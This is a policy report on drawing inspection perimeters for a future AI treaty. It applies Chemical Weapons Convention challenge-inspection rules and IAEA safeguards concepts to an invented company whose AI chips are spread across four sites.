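# Defining an inspection perimeter for distributed and networked AI compute

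## What a perimeter does in an on-site inspection

An on-site inspection is a visit by outside officials to a place where a state has promised to do, or not to do, certain things. Arms control has relied on such visits for decades at missile factories, chemical plants and nuclear sites. Every visit needs an inspection perimeter, the agreed outer boundary of the place inspectors may examine. The boundary around a factory is usually easy to find because there is a fence, and whatever matters is either inside it or has to leave through a gate. A boundary is harder to draw around the computing behind advanced AI, because one company can train one model in several buildings at once, some of them in different cities, and can move the work between them over a cable.

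As of December 2026, no AI treaty with inspections exists. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, called for a multilateral framework on AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants it within a year. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he listed independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models among its contents, but not inspections. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on superintelligence (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By late November they had also agreed to keep humans in major military AI decisions, though *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side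 had explained how that would work.

### Challenge inspections

Most arms control inspections are routine. A state declares what it has, and inspectors check the declaration against what they find at the site, without anyone alleging a violation. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carried out more than 5,500 inspections between April 1997 and June 2014, and the American Chemical Society describes the routine ones as cooperative.

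A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a place where one party suspects another of breaking an agreement, whether or not the place appears in any declaration. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives every member state the right to request one at any location in another member's territory or under its control, and the other state has to permit it. That state receives the request at least 12 hours before the team is due at the point of entry, so the notice period (the time between telling a state which place the team will inspect and the team's arrival or access) can be very short. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, but it must do so within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority of all its members. Neither the requesting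 state nor the inspected state takes part in that decision.

Challenge inspection rights are strong on paper, but governments have been reluctant to use them. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and observes that formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. For an AI treaty, the paper favors having anomalies in computing data trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Even with an automatic trigger, inspectors would still need to know where they may go when they arrive.

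### Three jobs for one line

The perimeter limits the inspectors' rights. Inside it, they can ask for access on negotiated terms that let the state protect secrets unrelated to the suspicion, which arms controllers call managed access. Outside it, they can do very little. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the part of the Chemical Weapons Convention that sets out the procedure, lets the team work outside the perimeter only in a band up to 50 metres wide. Even inside the perimeter, it allows the team to gather only facts that bear on the suspicion and forbids it to keep irrelevant material.

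The perimeter also determines what the state must account for. Inside it, the state may shroud equipment or refuse full access to a building, but must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the building is unrelated to the suspected breach. The state has no such duty for a locked hall across the road, outside the perimeter, so inspectors may never learn what was in it.

The perimeter also helps inspectors notice what leaves the site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that for thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Logging trucks at the gate was enough because an SS-20 is too large for a person to carry out. The chemical weapons rules rest on a similar idea. Inspectors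 log, photograph and film the vehicles that leave, but do not search people or their private cars. This approach suits AI much less well, because the most valuable thing on the site is data, which can leave by optical fiber without passing through the gate.

A perimeter that serves one of these purposes well can serve another badly. If negotiators widen it, the inspected state has fewer places to hide things but more to explain, and inspectors have more exits to watch and more unrelated secrets within their reach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the 1963 test-ban talks to show that the acceptable level of doubt is a political judgment. Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington was asking for seven. Neither figure came from seismologists; each reflected how much doubt a government could accept. The talks on a full ban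 failed, and the treaty that the two sides did sign left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Engineers can say what a given AI perimeter would miss, but governments would again have to decide how much they could tolerate.

### What there is to inspect

An AI chip is a processor used mainly to train and run AI models. One chip is far too slow for a leading model, so companies network many of them into a cluster that can work on one job. The job that matters most for a treaty is the training run, the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine its behavior. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats AI development as large-scale when it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and estimates that the leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands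 of chips in early 2025.

In a typical training run, groups of chips work through different portions of the training data, each with its own copy of the model. The groups keep their copies consistent by exchanging updates, a process called synchronization. When the groups are in different buildings, inspectors have nearly as much reason to examine the links between the buildings as the buildings themselves. The operator also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to resume the run, usually so that work isn't lost when a machine breaks down. But the run can resume from a checkpoint in any building that has suitable chips, software and access to the data, including a building that the inspectors have no right to enter.

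A campus is a group of data center buildings on one piece of land under one operator. A cloud region is a named group of data centers in one area that a cloud provider sells to customers as one location. Customers choose a region by name and need not know which building runs their computing work.

Baker and colleagues use "cluster" for equipment and "data center" for the facility that houses it, so one data center can hold several clusters. They also count chips scattered over many locations as a single cluster if one entity controls them all, so a cluster can extend beyond one data center. They acknowledge that this usage is unconventional. It is useful for addressing evasion, but it leaves an inspector without a single physical boundary around the cluster.

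The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual reasons for building inspections around chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count, and they are used in large, conspicuous quantities. Supply is also concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced chips.

### A company with four sites

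From here on, this report uses the example of an invented company that owns 400,000 identical AI chips in four places. All its figures are invented too.

| Place | Location | AI chips | Data links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building A | Home campus | 100,000 | 10 Tbit/s to B |
| Building B | Home campus | 100,000 | 10 Tbit/s to A; 1 Tbit/s to C |
| Campus C | 1,100 km from the home campus | 150,000 | 1 Tbit/s to B; 5 Gbit/s to D |
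| Site D | Abroad | 50,000 | 5 Gbit/s to C |

A terabit (Tbit) is a trillion bits and a gigabit (Gbit) is a billion, so the A–B link has 10 times the capacity of the B–C link, which has 200 times the capacity of the C–D link. A perimeter around the home campus contains exactly half of the company's chips. Whether that is enough depends on what the inspectors are trying to find out.

### How many chips are present

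A chip count is the simplest thing inspectors can ask for, and the data center's walls are the right perimeter for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors match unique chip identifiers against a list, count the chips, and compare the data center's actual power draw with the draw expected from the declared number. Unexplained extra power draw suggests undeclared chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centers as deployable now, though it is labor-intensive and cannot be continuous.

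For a count, the perimeter has to enclose every room that could hold chips, and the data links hardly matter. Inspectors on the home campus should find 200,000 chips in A and B. If they find 230,000, then 30,000 were undeclared. A count of 200,000 confirms the declaration for that campus on that day but tells inspectors nothing new about C and D. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the search for hidden clusters inside known data centers from the search for clusters elsewhere, which a better count on the campus does not help.

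A correct chip count also doesn't show that the operator is behaving well. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A chemical inspector who finds sarin where there should be none has more or less finished, but an AI inspector who finds 100,000 chips still has to determine what they are used for.

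### What the chips are computing

Inspectors may want to know what the chips are doing. A treaty could, for example, distinguish between training a model and inference, which is running a finished one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft that no state has adopted, would have operators declare their workloads, and it suggests limiting bandwidth between chips as one way to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. Baker and colleagues discuss network taps, which copy the traffic on a link so that it can later be checked against what the operator declared.

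The natural perimeter for distributed AI compute is the set of chips working on one job and the links among them, and building walls are a poor guide to it. Suppose chips in buildings A and B are training one model and inspectors can enter only A. They would see 100,000 chips constantly exchanging data with B, but could check only about half of the computation. A perimeter can also be too wide. If a building holds unrelated jobs for several customers, a perimeter drawn at its outer wall would expose all of those jobs when inspectors need to see only one.

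This kind of check is also much less mature than counting. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries would accept needs more research and testing.

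### Whether a whole training run is lawful

The most demanding check concerns the whole training run. Daley uses a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and may not carry one out undeclared and unmonitored. We can arbitrarily set that limit at 25 million chip-days, where one chip-day is one chip working for one day. Over 100 days, A and B together supply 20 million chip-days, which is under the limit. If C joins the same run, it adds 15 million, and the total of 35 million exceeds the limit.

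Inspectors confined to the home campus could correctly count every chip there and establish what each was computing, yet still clear an illegal run that also used other sites. To catch such a run, the perimeter has to include every site that contributed, for as long as the run lasted. A run takes months but a challenge inspection takes days, so a site that contributed early may be doing innocent work by the time inspectors arrive. They would need trustworthy records of the earlier work, which a physical perimeter can't provide.

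Splitting a run across sites also defeats limits that apply to each site separately. Baker and colleagues consider a cheat who stays under the threshold in declared clusters and again in undeclared ones, so that two small violations add up to a large one. They suggest halving the threshold for each of the two checks. With more sites, the threshold must be lower still. A run that exceeds the limit across four sites must exceed a quarter of it in at least one, but need not exceed half of it in any, so four sites call for a threshold of a quarter of the limit, and forty sites for a fortieth. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training over many distant data centers will lose little efficiency, and conclude that verification must then reach small data centers as well as large ones. If they are right, a perimeter around the biggest campus is little more than a starting point for inspection.

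Site D adds a legal difficulty to the technical ones, because a government that has agreed to open A, B and C cannot open a site under another government's jurisdiction. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can get around some forms of hardware verification by renting data center capacity in other jurisdictions. Daley accepts that his two-country agreement would need cooperation from other states that host chips and cloud services to work.

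## The chemical weapons rules for drawing a perimeter, applied to a data center campus

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex gives a step-by-step procedure for drawing a perimeter around a site that a government would rather keep closed. Its drafters had chemical plants and military sites in mind, but negotiators of an AI treaty might well start by copying it. We will try the procedure on the invented company's home campus, after describing the campus in a little more detail.

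Suppose a security fence, 900 metres by 600, surrounds buildings A and B, the substation that powers them, and a storage hall for spare servers and disks. The substation also has its own fence. The fiber to campus C joins a telecom company's network in a small hut 40 metres outside the main fence. A foreign government suspects an undeclared training run on this campus and requests a challenge inspection.

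### The requested perimeter

The requesting state proposes the first perimeter. Under paragraph 7, it must identify the site as specifically as possible, using a site diagram tied to a reference point with geographic coordinates. If possible, it gives those coordinates to the nearest second and adds a drawing of the boundary it wants, called the requested perimeter. One second of latitude is about 31 metres, so rounding alone can put the reference point about 15 metres off.

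Satellite images help in drawing the perimeter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the features an analyst can identify in them. Fences and entrances are visible at most industrial sites, and a large data center usually also has visible main halls, a substation, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment. The Federation says a big building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. A government looking for working chips might leave a warehouse out of its request, but the building could hold spare chips that nobody has counted.

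Paragraph 8 requires the line to run at least 10 metres outside any building or other structure. The line must not cut through an existing security enclosure, and it must also run at least 10 metres outside any enclosure the requesting state wants to include. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains the gap. The inspected state can keep inspectors out of particular buildings, but if the requesting state could draw the line along a building's outer wall, it might be able to force access to the building.

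On the home campus, the obvious perimeter is a rectangle 10 metres outside the main fence, measuring 920 metres by 620. It includes A, B, the substation and the storage hall. The fiber hut is 30 metres outside this perimeter, within the 50-metre band where inspectors may work, but paragraph 37 lets them enter a building in that band only if the inspected state agrees. To include the hut, the requesting state would have to know what it was and extend the perimeter at least 10 metres beyond it.

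The requesting state can also request an inspection of only part of a site. According to the U.S. government, the line may run inside a fence that surrounds the whole site, as long as it stays inside all the way round. A request could therefore cover building A alone, but not half the substation, because that line would cut through the inner fence. If the requested line breaks any of these rules, the inspection team must redraw it under paragraph 9 so that it complies. Redrawing is likely to be common, because the line must satisfy a 10-metre rule and its reference point can be 15 metres off.

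### When the state has declared the place

Paragraph 15 sets a faster procedure for places that the state has already declared under the treaty. If the requested perimeter fits inside the declared perimeter, which is the outer boundary of the declared facility, the declared one becomes the final perimeter, the line that governs the inspection. It can be reduced to match the request only if the inspected state agrees. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of arriving at the point of entry, usually an airport. At most declared facilities, a briefing and a discussion of the team's plan follow, which together may take no more than three hours, so the team gets access within 27 hours of arriving at the point of entry.

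In challenge inspections, the fast procedure applies only to the declared plant, not to the plant site around it, as the U.S. government points out. Part I of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines a plant as a relatively self-contained area, structure or building. It defines a plant site as a local group of one or more plants under one operational control, together with common infrastructure such as utilities, laboratories and warehouses.

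If an AI treaty copied this and the company declared A and B as two separate plants, inspectors could be inside building A in about a day. A request that also covered the substation and the storage hall would be larger than either declared perimeter, so it would follow the slow procedure for undeclared places. Negotiators could easily draft a rule requiring operators to declare the whole campus, with a perimeter that includes any hut or vault where data links leave the property. Getting operators to accept it would be much harder, since they would give up several days of preparation for everything on the campus at once.

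### The alternative perimeter and the clock

At an undeclared site, the inspected state has 24 hours after the team's arrival to accept the requested perimeter or propose an alternative. Paragraph 17 requires the alternative to include the whole of the requested perimeter, so the state can't use it to exclude building B. Beyond that, the alternative only "should" bear a close relationship to the original, and the state should show this in at least two of three ways: not significantly increasing the area, keeping a short, uniform distance between the two lines, or leaving part of the requested perimeter visible from the new one. The U.S. government expects alternatives to stay close in almost all cases, but concludes that, because the paragraph uses "should", the inspected state can ultimately draw the line wherever it wishes, provided the requested perimeter is inside.

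If the home campus's government moved the perimeter out by 500 metres on every side, the enclosed area would grow more than fivefold, from 0.57 to 3.1 square kilometres. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarizes a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries discussed why a state might do this. One motive is to keep inspectors far from sensitive buildings while they wait at the perimeter. Another is to dilute the search, because a larger site has more places to hide things taken out of the suspicious buildings.

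Dilution would probably work less well for chips than for chemicals. A working cluster needs a lot of power and cooling, and the trucks needed to scatter 100,000 chips around the neighborhood in a few days would be noticeable. Disks would be easier to scatter unnoticed. Enlarging the perimeter also has a disadvantage for the inspected state here, because the fiber hut would then be inside the final perimeter, where paragraph 38 obliges the state to negotiate access. If the requesting state has overlooked the hut, the inspected state may do better to accept the tight rectangle at once.

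If the two sides cannot agree, the inspected state takes the team to the alternative perimeter and negotiations continue there. If they still disagree after 72 hours, paragraph 21 makes the alternative perimeter final, which favors the inspected state. The state cannot use the deadlock to delay the inspection indefinitely, because access to the requested area has its own deadline. The table below gives the limits for an undeclared site, and its last column assumes the shortest notice the treaty allows.

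| Step | Limit, counted from the team's arrival at the point of entry | Hours since the state learned the location |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State learns the location | At least 12 hours before | 0 |
| State accepts the requested perimeter or proposes an alternative | 24 hours after | 36 |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours after | 48 |
| Team gets access inside the requested perimeter | 108 hours after | 120 |

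The inspected state can therefore have five full days between learning which site is under suspicion and letting anyone in, and an operator can copy a checkpoint elsewhere in far less time. Paragraph 39 requires access "as soon as possible", with 108 hours as the outer limit, but governments disagree about how to read that. Tucker notes that the U.S. Department of Defense treated the full 108 hours as an absolute right. The inspection itself may last up to 84 hours unless the state agrees to extend it.

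To preserve surprise, the requesting state can withhold the site's location until the inspectorate needs it to give the 12 hours' notice. The initial request must still name the state to be inspected, the point of entry, and the size and type of the site. This rule would be worth copying, but it is less useful against a company with only a few large campuses, since "a data center of about 50 hectares" may describe just one of them.

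### Whether one request can cover several places

Campus C is 1,100 km away, too far for any sensible perimeter around A and B to include it. It has the same operator as the home campus, but it still fails the plant-site definition, which also requires the plants to be local to one another.

The requesting state probably could not name both campuses in one request. Part I defines the inspection site as "any facility or area" at which an inspection takes place, and the perimeter as the external boundary of that site, defined by coordinates or by a description on a map. These terms are all singular, as are the site and the reference point in paragraph 7. The definitions don't expressly rule out a boundary in two pieces, so a lawyer could argue for one. But according to Tucker, the requested perimeter must be a single continuous line, even when a large site consists of several areas that don't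 touch. Although no tribunal or inspection has tested the point, I think the singular reading is clearly the more natural one.

A single perimeter can still enclose separate buildings that are close together. If the storage hall stood across a public road from the main fence, the requesting state could draw one loop around everything, including the road. Extending the loop to campus C would be impractical. Even a corridor 100 metres wide would enclose 110 square kilometres of other people's land, and the line could not cut through any fence on the way. In the United States, the government would also need a separate warrant for each owner who refused entry.

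The requesting state would have to file two requests instead. Article IX sets no limit on the number of requests, and under paragraph 3 of Part X a government can ask in advance whether the inspectorate can act immediately. The U.S. government describes this advance check as a way to avoid overloading the system. Each request would have its own perimeter, mandate and timetable. Site D would need a third request, which would also involve the state where the site is located, the Host State. Almost all of the fiber between B and C would lie outside both perimeters, and neither team would have a right to examine it.

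### Exits for trucks, but not for data

Within 12 hours of the team's arrival at the point of entry, the inspected state has to start recording vehicles that leave the requested perimeter by land, air or water. If the state got the minimum notice, that deadline falls 24 hours after it learned the location, and it need not record anything before then. The inspectors take over the recording when they reach the perimeter. The U.S. government says the purpose is to record and perhaps discourage attempts to remove evidence before the team reaches the site. The state has no duty to stop or search the vehicles.

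These rules, set out in paragraphs 23 to 31, do not mention data links. On the home campus, the state would have to log a van leaving the storage hall but could let any amount of data pass through the fiber hut without making a record. Inspectors have the right to go to other parts of the perimeter and check that there is "no other exit activity", but that phrase comes straight after a list of measures for vehicle exits, so applying it to a buried cable would strain its meaning. Paragraph 27 allows extra monitoring procedures, including sensors, if both sides agree. A cooperative government could accept a network tap on that basis, but one with something to hide would refuse, as the rules allow.

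Tucker reports that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which would have to rely on the inspected state's own monitoring of vehicles, considered it "utterly lacking in credibility". In one trial at a commercial chemical plant, the inspection coincided with a change of shift and dozens of vehicles left together. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tanker trucks and large trucks carrying drums. That choice is reasonable when the evidence is a chemical in bulk, but it would be a poor one at a data center, where the evidence could fit on disks in the trunk of a private car, which inspectors are not allowed to search anyway.

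### What the rules have been through in practice

No government had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, more than 28 years after the treaty entered into force, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States had instead asked for other kinds of missions, which the OPCW set up case by case, in Syria, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere.

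In March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom filed a joint request for clarification under paragraph 4 of Article IX, a step short of a challenge inspection. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records the request, Russia's response eight days later, and a further letter from France in May. Under paragraph 4, the state in question has ten days to supply an explanation through the Executive Council. It does not have to let anyone in, so such a request needs no perimeter.

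The OPCW continues to train for challenge inspections. In the year to July 2025 it ran a workshop for 16 people on these inspections and investigations of alleged use, and rehearsed complex scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia. It also reported that, at the end of May 2025, the governments of 51 of the 193 member states had yet to designate a point of entry, which only they can do. Every time limit in the table above counts from the team's arrival at a point of entry.

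Governments have also practiced challenge inspections on their own sites, starting before the treaty was finished. Spain submitted a report on one trial to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva negotiating forum, in June 1992. By 2002, according to Tucker, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had held trials too. Their teams had about ten people, which is probably too few for a major industrial site.

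The most detailed account of a perimeter dispute is a fictional case discussed at the 2002 workshop. The site is a chemical complex of about 700 acres with some 50 structures, and the requested perimeter runs just outside its fence. Sixteen hours after the advance team lands, the host government proposes a somewhat larger perimeter, which would put much of the inspectors' 50-metre band on a public highway and a railroad. OPCW headquarters accepts within an hour but wants the line on the eastern bank of a river instead of the western one. The host agrees, but only 28 hours after the advance team's arrival, four hours past the treaty's limit for perimeter talks at the point of entry. By then it has also insisted on waiting for the rest of the team and examining all the equipment. The inspectors reach the site at hour 33, and the host then keeps them outside until hour 108.

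An organizer scripted those timings, so they are weak evidence of how a real government would behave. They do show that settling the perimeter early does not necessarily get inspectors in sooner, because the host can still use the full 108 hours. An AI treaty would have to shorten that limit to guarantee faster access.

The workshop also noted that maps sent by fax or similar means usually show much less detail than inspectors find on the ground, so the two sides may have to work out which side of a road the requested line is on before they can argue about moving it. On the home campus, a 40-metre error would be enough to leave the fiber hut on the wrong side of the line.

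## Facility, site and location in nuclear safeguards

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) often arrive with a map that the inspected state drew for them months earlier, so the visit need not begin with a dispute over the boundary. The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, and calls these checks safeguards. The chemical weapons rules have one perimeter for each inspection, whereas safeguards distinguish several kinds of place and give inspectors different rights in each.

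The IAEA built this system in two stages. The model for the basic agreement is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), known as INFCIRC/153. A state that signs a basic agreement accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, but routine inspections cover only agreed "strategic points" and the records. Iraq exploited that limit. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* (2010) recounts that Iraq pursued part of its secret weapons program in buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting. In 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol (reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) says that a state that adopts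 the protocol must give inspectors broader access to information and locations than the basic agreement does.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have never been under the full safeguards system. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons, and the IAEA (2022) lists both countries among the five nuclear-weapon states. Each of those five chooses which of the Additional Protocol's measures to accept. An AI treaty modeled on the full system would therefore require more of both countries than they have had to accept for their own nuclear industries.

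### Facilities and the effective kilogram

Under paragraph 106 of INFCIRC/153, seven kinds of installation automatically count as facilities, including reactors, fuel fabrication plants and separate storage installations. Any other location counts if more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material is customarily used there.

An effective kilogram is a weighted unit. For plutonium it is simply the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the formula is:

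effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

One effective kilogram can therefore be 1 kilogram of plutonium, 1.2 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, 25 kilograms enriched to 20%, or 625 kilograms enriched to 4%. A place needs less material to count as a facility when that material is closer to weapons grade.

An AI treaty would need a weighted unit too, because a plain count treats an old chip and a new one alike. It could use the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip. Suppose the treaty set its threshold at 10,000 H100-equivalents, and each of the invented company's chips counted as two. Any location that customarily held more than 5,000 of those chips would be an AI facility. A, B, C and D would all qualify, and even D would hold ten times the threshold.

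The list of automatic facilities is also worth copying. An AI version could include chip warehouses and data centers built for AI, whatever they held on a given day. INFCIRC/153 requires states to supply design information before nuclear material enters a new facility. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explain that a closed-down facility remains a facility until the state declares it decommissioned and the agency agrees. Under a similar rule, an operator who removed the chips from a building but left the power and cooling in place would still have a declared facility there.

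The company could avoid this threshold too by dividing campus C's 150,000 chips among 30 distant buildings, because the 5,000 chips in each would not exceed the limit. Nuclear rules classify such small sites as "locations outside facilities". Article 18.j of the Additional Protocol defines these as any place, other than a facility, where people customarily use one effective kilogram or less of nuclear material. The material there is still under safeguards, and the state must report where it is, what it is for and who uses it.

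States can ask the IAEA to exempt small quantities, but the exemptions count against a national limit. The ordinary limit for plutonium and enriched uranium together is one kilogram, with the uranium again weighted by enrichment. Similarly, a state must give notice of export shipments of less than one effective kilogram if those to the same country add up to more than one effective kilogram within three months.

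For chips, a national ceiling on exemptions would counter splitting better than an ever lower threshold at each site. If a country could exempt no more than 10,000 H100-equivalents in total, the company could still use 30 small buildings, but at least 29 of them would have to be declared. Inspectors would not need to visit every building often. INFCIRC/153 allows at most one routine inspection a year where neither the inventory nor the annual throughput exceeds five effective kilograms.

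### The site and its essential services

Article 18.b of the protocol defines a site as the area around a facility that the state marks out in the design information it gives the IAEA. The site must also include every co-located installation "for the provision or use of essential services". The article's examples include waste stores and hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. The state must describe each building on the site and attach a map.

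The IAEA's non-binding guidelines add electrical substations, cooling towers, workshops and general stores to the examples. On the home campus, that would include the substation and the hall for spare servers and disks. The fiber hut is less clear, because it is outside the fence and connects to a telecom company's network. But under the guidelines, an installation adjacent to the site belongs in the declaration if it provides an essential service, such as computing, and ownership should not matter. On that reading, the inspected state has to put the hut on the map. Under the chemical weapons rules, the requesting state would have had to find out about the hut on its own.

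Microsoft's Fairwater design shows why an AI treaty would need such a clause. Lockwood, a specialist who compiled notes on the design from the company's announcements and other sources, describes three main parts. A two-story building houses hundreds of thousands of NVIDIA chips, which Microsoft operates as a single cluster. An air-cooled building beside it holds exabytes of storage (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and millions of general-purpose processor cores, which process data for training. The third part is a cooling plant.

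If a treaty defined the inspected place only by its AI chips, it would cover only the building that houses them. Inspectors could count every chip without entering the storage building, where they would most expect to find training data, checkpoints and job records. That would repeat the mistake made in Iraq, where the important activity was next door to the inspected one. An essential-services clause would bring in the storage building and the cooling plant, whose load is a useful check on how many chips are running.

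The clause depends on the word "co-located", however, which is a weaker test for computing than for nuclear work. A company could keep its storage 100 kilometres from its chips and connect the two by fiber. The guidelines would leave out this storage, since they call for states to declare essential services only when they are near the facility. They also leave out ordinary utilities elsewhere, such as a distant substation. For AI, it would make more sense to require declaration of any storage that holds a declared run's checkpoints or training data, however far away it is, and to give inspectors the power readings wherever the meter is.

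Campus C can't be part of the home site either. The guidelines allow a site to have separate areas, but this is meant for places that have changed over time or have an essential service a short distance away. Campus C is 1,100 kilometres away, so it is a separate site, even if its chips are used every day for the same training run as those in A and B. To group them as one site, a treaty would have to define the site by its network connections instead of its land.

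### Access on the site and beyond it

A state's duty to open a building to inspectors is stricter if the building is on the site. The table lists the nuclear rules, and its last column shows where in the company example similar rules would apply.

| Kind of place | Minimum notice | What the state must allow | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic points in a facility | 24 hours or a week, though some visits can be unannounced | Routine inspection | Chip halls in A and B |
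| Any place on a site | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already visiting the site | Access | Storage hall, substation, fiber hut |
| Certain other places, including ones related to a site's work | 24 hours | Access or, if the state is unable to give it, other means of satisfying the IAEA | Remote store for checkpoints |
| Anywhere else the IAEA specifies | 24 hours | Environmental sampling there or, if the state is unable to allow it, nearby or by other means | Unexplained warehouse |

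These periods are much shorter than the five days that can pass under the chemical weapons rules. Inspectors on a routine visit to building A could ask to see the storage hall and be inside it the same morning. In exceptional circumstances, they can give less than two hours' notice. The state can insist on managed access to protect commercial secrets, but under Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, this must not prevent the IAEA from getting credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there.

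Although access is fast, IAEA inspectors may not check the state's expanded declaration "mechanistically or systematically". They can visit places on a site selectively to look for undeclared activity, but they need a question or an inconsistency to resolve before visiting the places in the table's third row.

Article 2.b.(ii) is probably the most useful provision for distributed training. If the IAEA thinks a place outside a site might be functionally related to the site's work, it can name that place, and the state must make every reasonable effort to describe what happens there and who does it. An AI inspectorate could use such a rule to ask about a distant storage building, or an equipment station on the fiber between B and C, without having to show that the place was near anything. The state's duty is weaker than it is on the site, though, and an uncooperative government could argue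 about what was reasonable.

The sampling right in the last row is harder to apply to AI compute. Environmental sampling means wiping surfaces and analyzing the wipes in a laboratory for traces of undeclared material or activity, as the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains. A training run leaves no comparable traces on surfaces. Inspectors could measure a warehouse's heat or power draw from outside, which might reveal a working cluster but would not reveal a run that ended last month or a stored checkpoint.

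### The material balance area

Facilities and sites determine where inspectors may go. The IAEA uses a different unit for bookkeeping, the material balance area. Paragraph 110 of INFCIRC/153 defines it as an area where the quantity of material in every transfer in or out can be determined, and where the stock inside can be determined when necessary. The definition doesn't mention a fence, and one plant can contain several balance areas. The IAEA can also combine areas at distinct sites into one for its own accounts if that suits its verification needs.

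At the end of each accounting period, the books should match the stock:

unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose the home campus is one balance area. It starts the quarter with 200,000 chips, receives 12,000 from the manufacturer, sends 8,000 to campus C and scraps 1,500 under supervision. The book inventory is therefore 202,500. If inspectors count 202,100, then 400 chips are unaccounted for, and the operator must explain the shortfall.

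Material accounting works better for chips than for nuclear material in one respect. Plutonium in a processing plant can be in bulk form, and every measurement of it has some error, so the IAEA has to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can identify which ones are missing and trace their last recorded movements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the system this would need: unique identifiers, a chip registry, a chain of custody and random audits.

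The right to combine areas matters more for AI than for most nuclear plants. If A, B and C form one balance area, the 8,000 chips sent to C stay inside it, so they drop out of the calculation. The area opens with 350,000 chips and should close with 360,500. If the count at C is correct, inspectors find 360,100, so the same 400 are missing, although the combined figure does not show which campus lost them. The count also depends on timing, because an operator could drive chips from one campus to another between two counts. Still, an accounting unit can cover every chip in a training run even when no site boundary can.

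The IAEA can also set up a special material balance area around a process step, at a state's request, to help protect commercially sensitive information. For AI compute, inspectors might account for the chips entering and leaving a hall with a secret cooling or network design, and see much less of what was inside. They would still need to verify the stock there, perhaps by sending each chip an electronic challenge and checking the response.

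Site D is abroad, so the state hosting it would account for it. INFCIRC/153 makes the exporting state responsible for nuclear material until the recipient state takes over, which must happen by the time the material arrives. That rule would work for shipments of chips. Until then, D's host state might have been under very light rules. According to the IAEA, a state with little or no nuclear material can suspend most of the detailed procedures, but under the current terms it can't do so once it has or plans a nuclear facility. If an AI treaty copied that, planning a data center the size of D would be enough to bring in the full rules.

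### Why checkpoints do not balance

Nuclear accounting works because material cannot be copied, and material that leaves one place is no longer there. Reactors do change the stock by making plutonium and using up uranium, but the accounts have entries for both.

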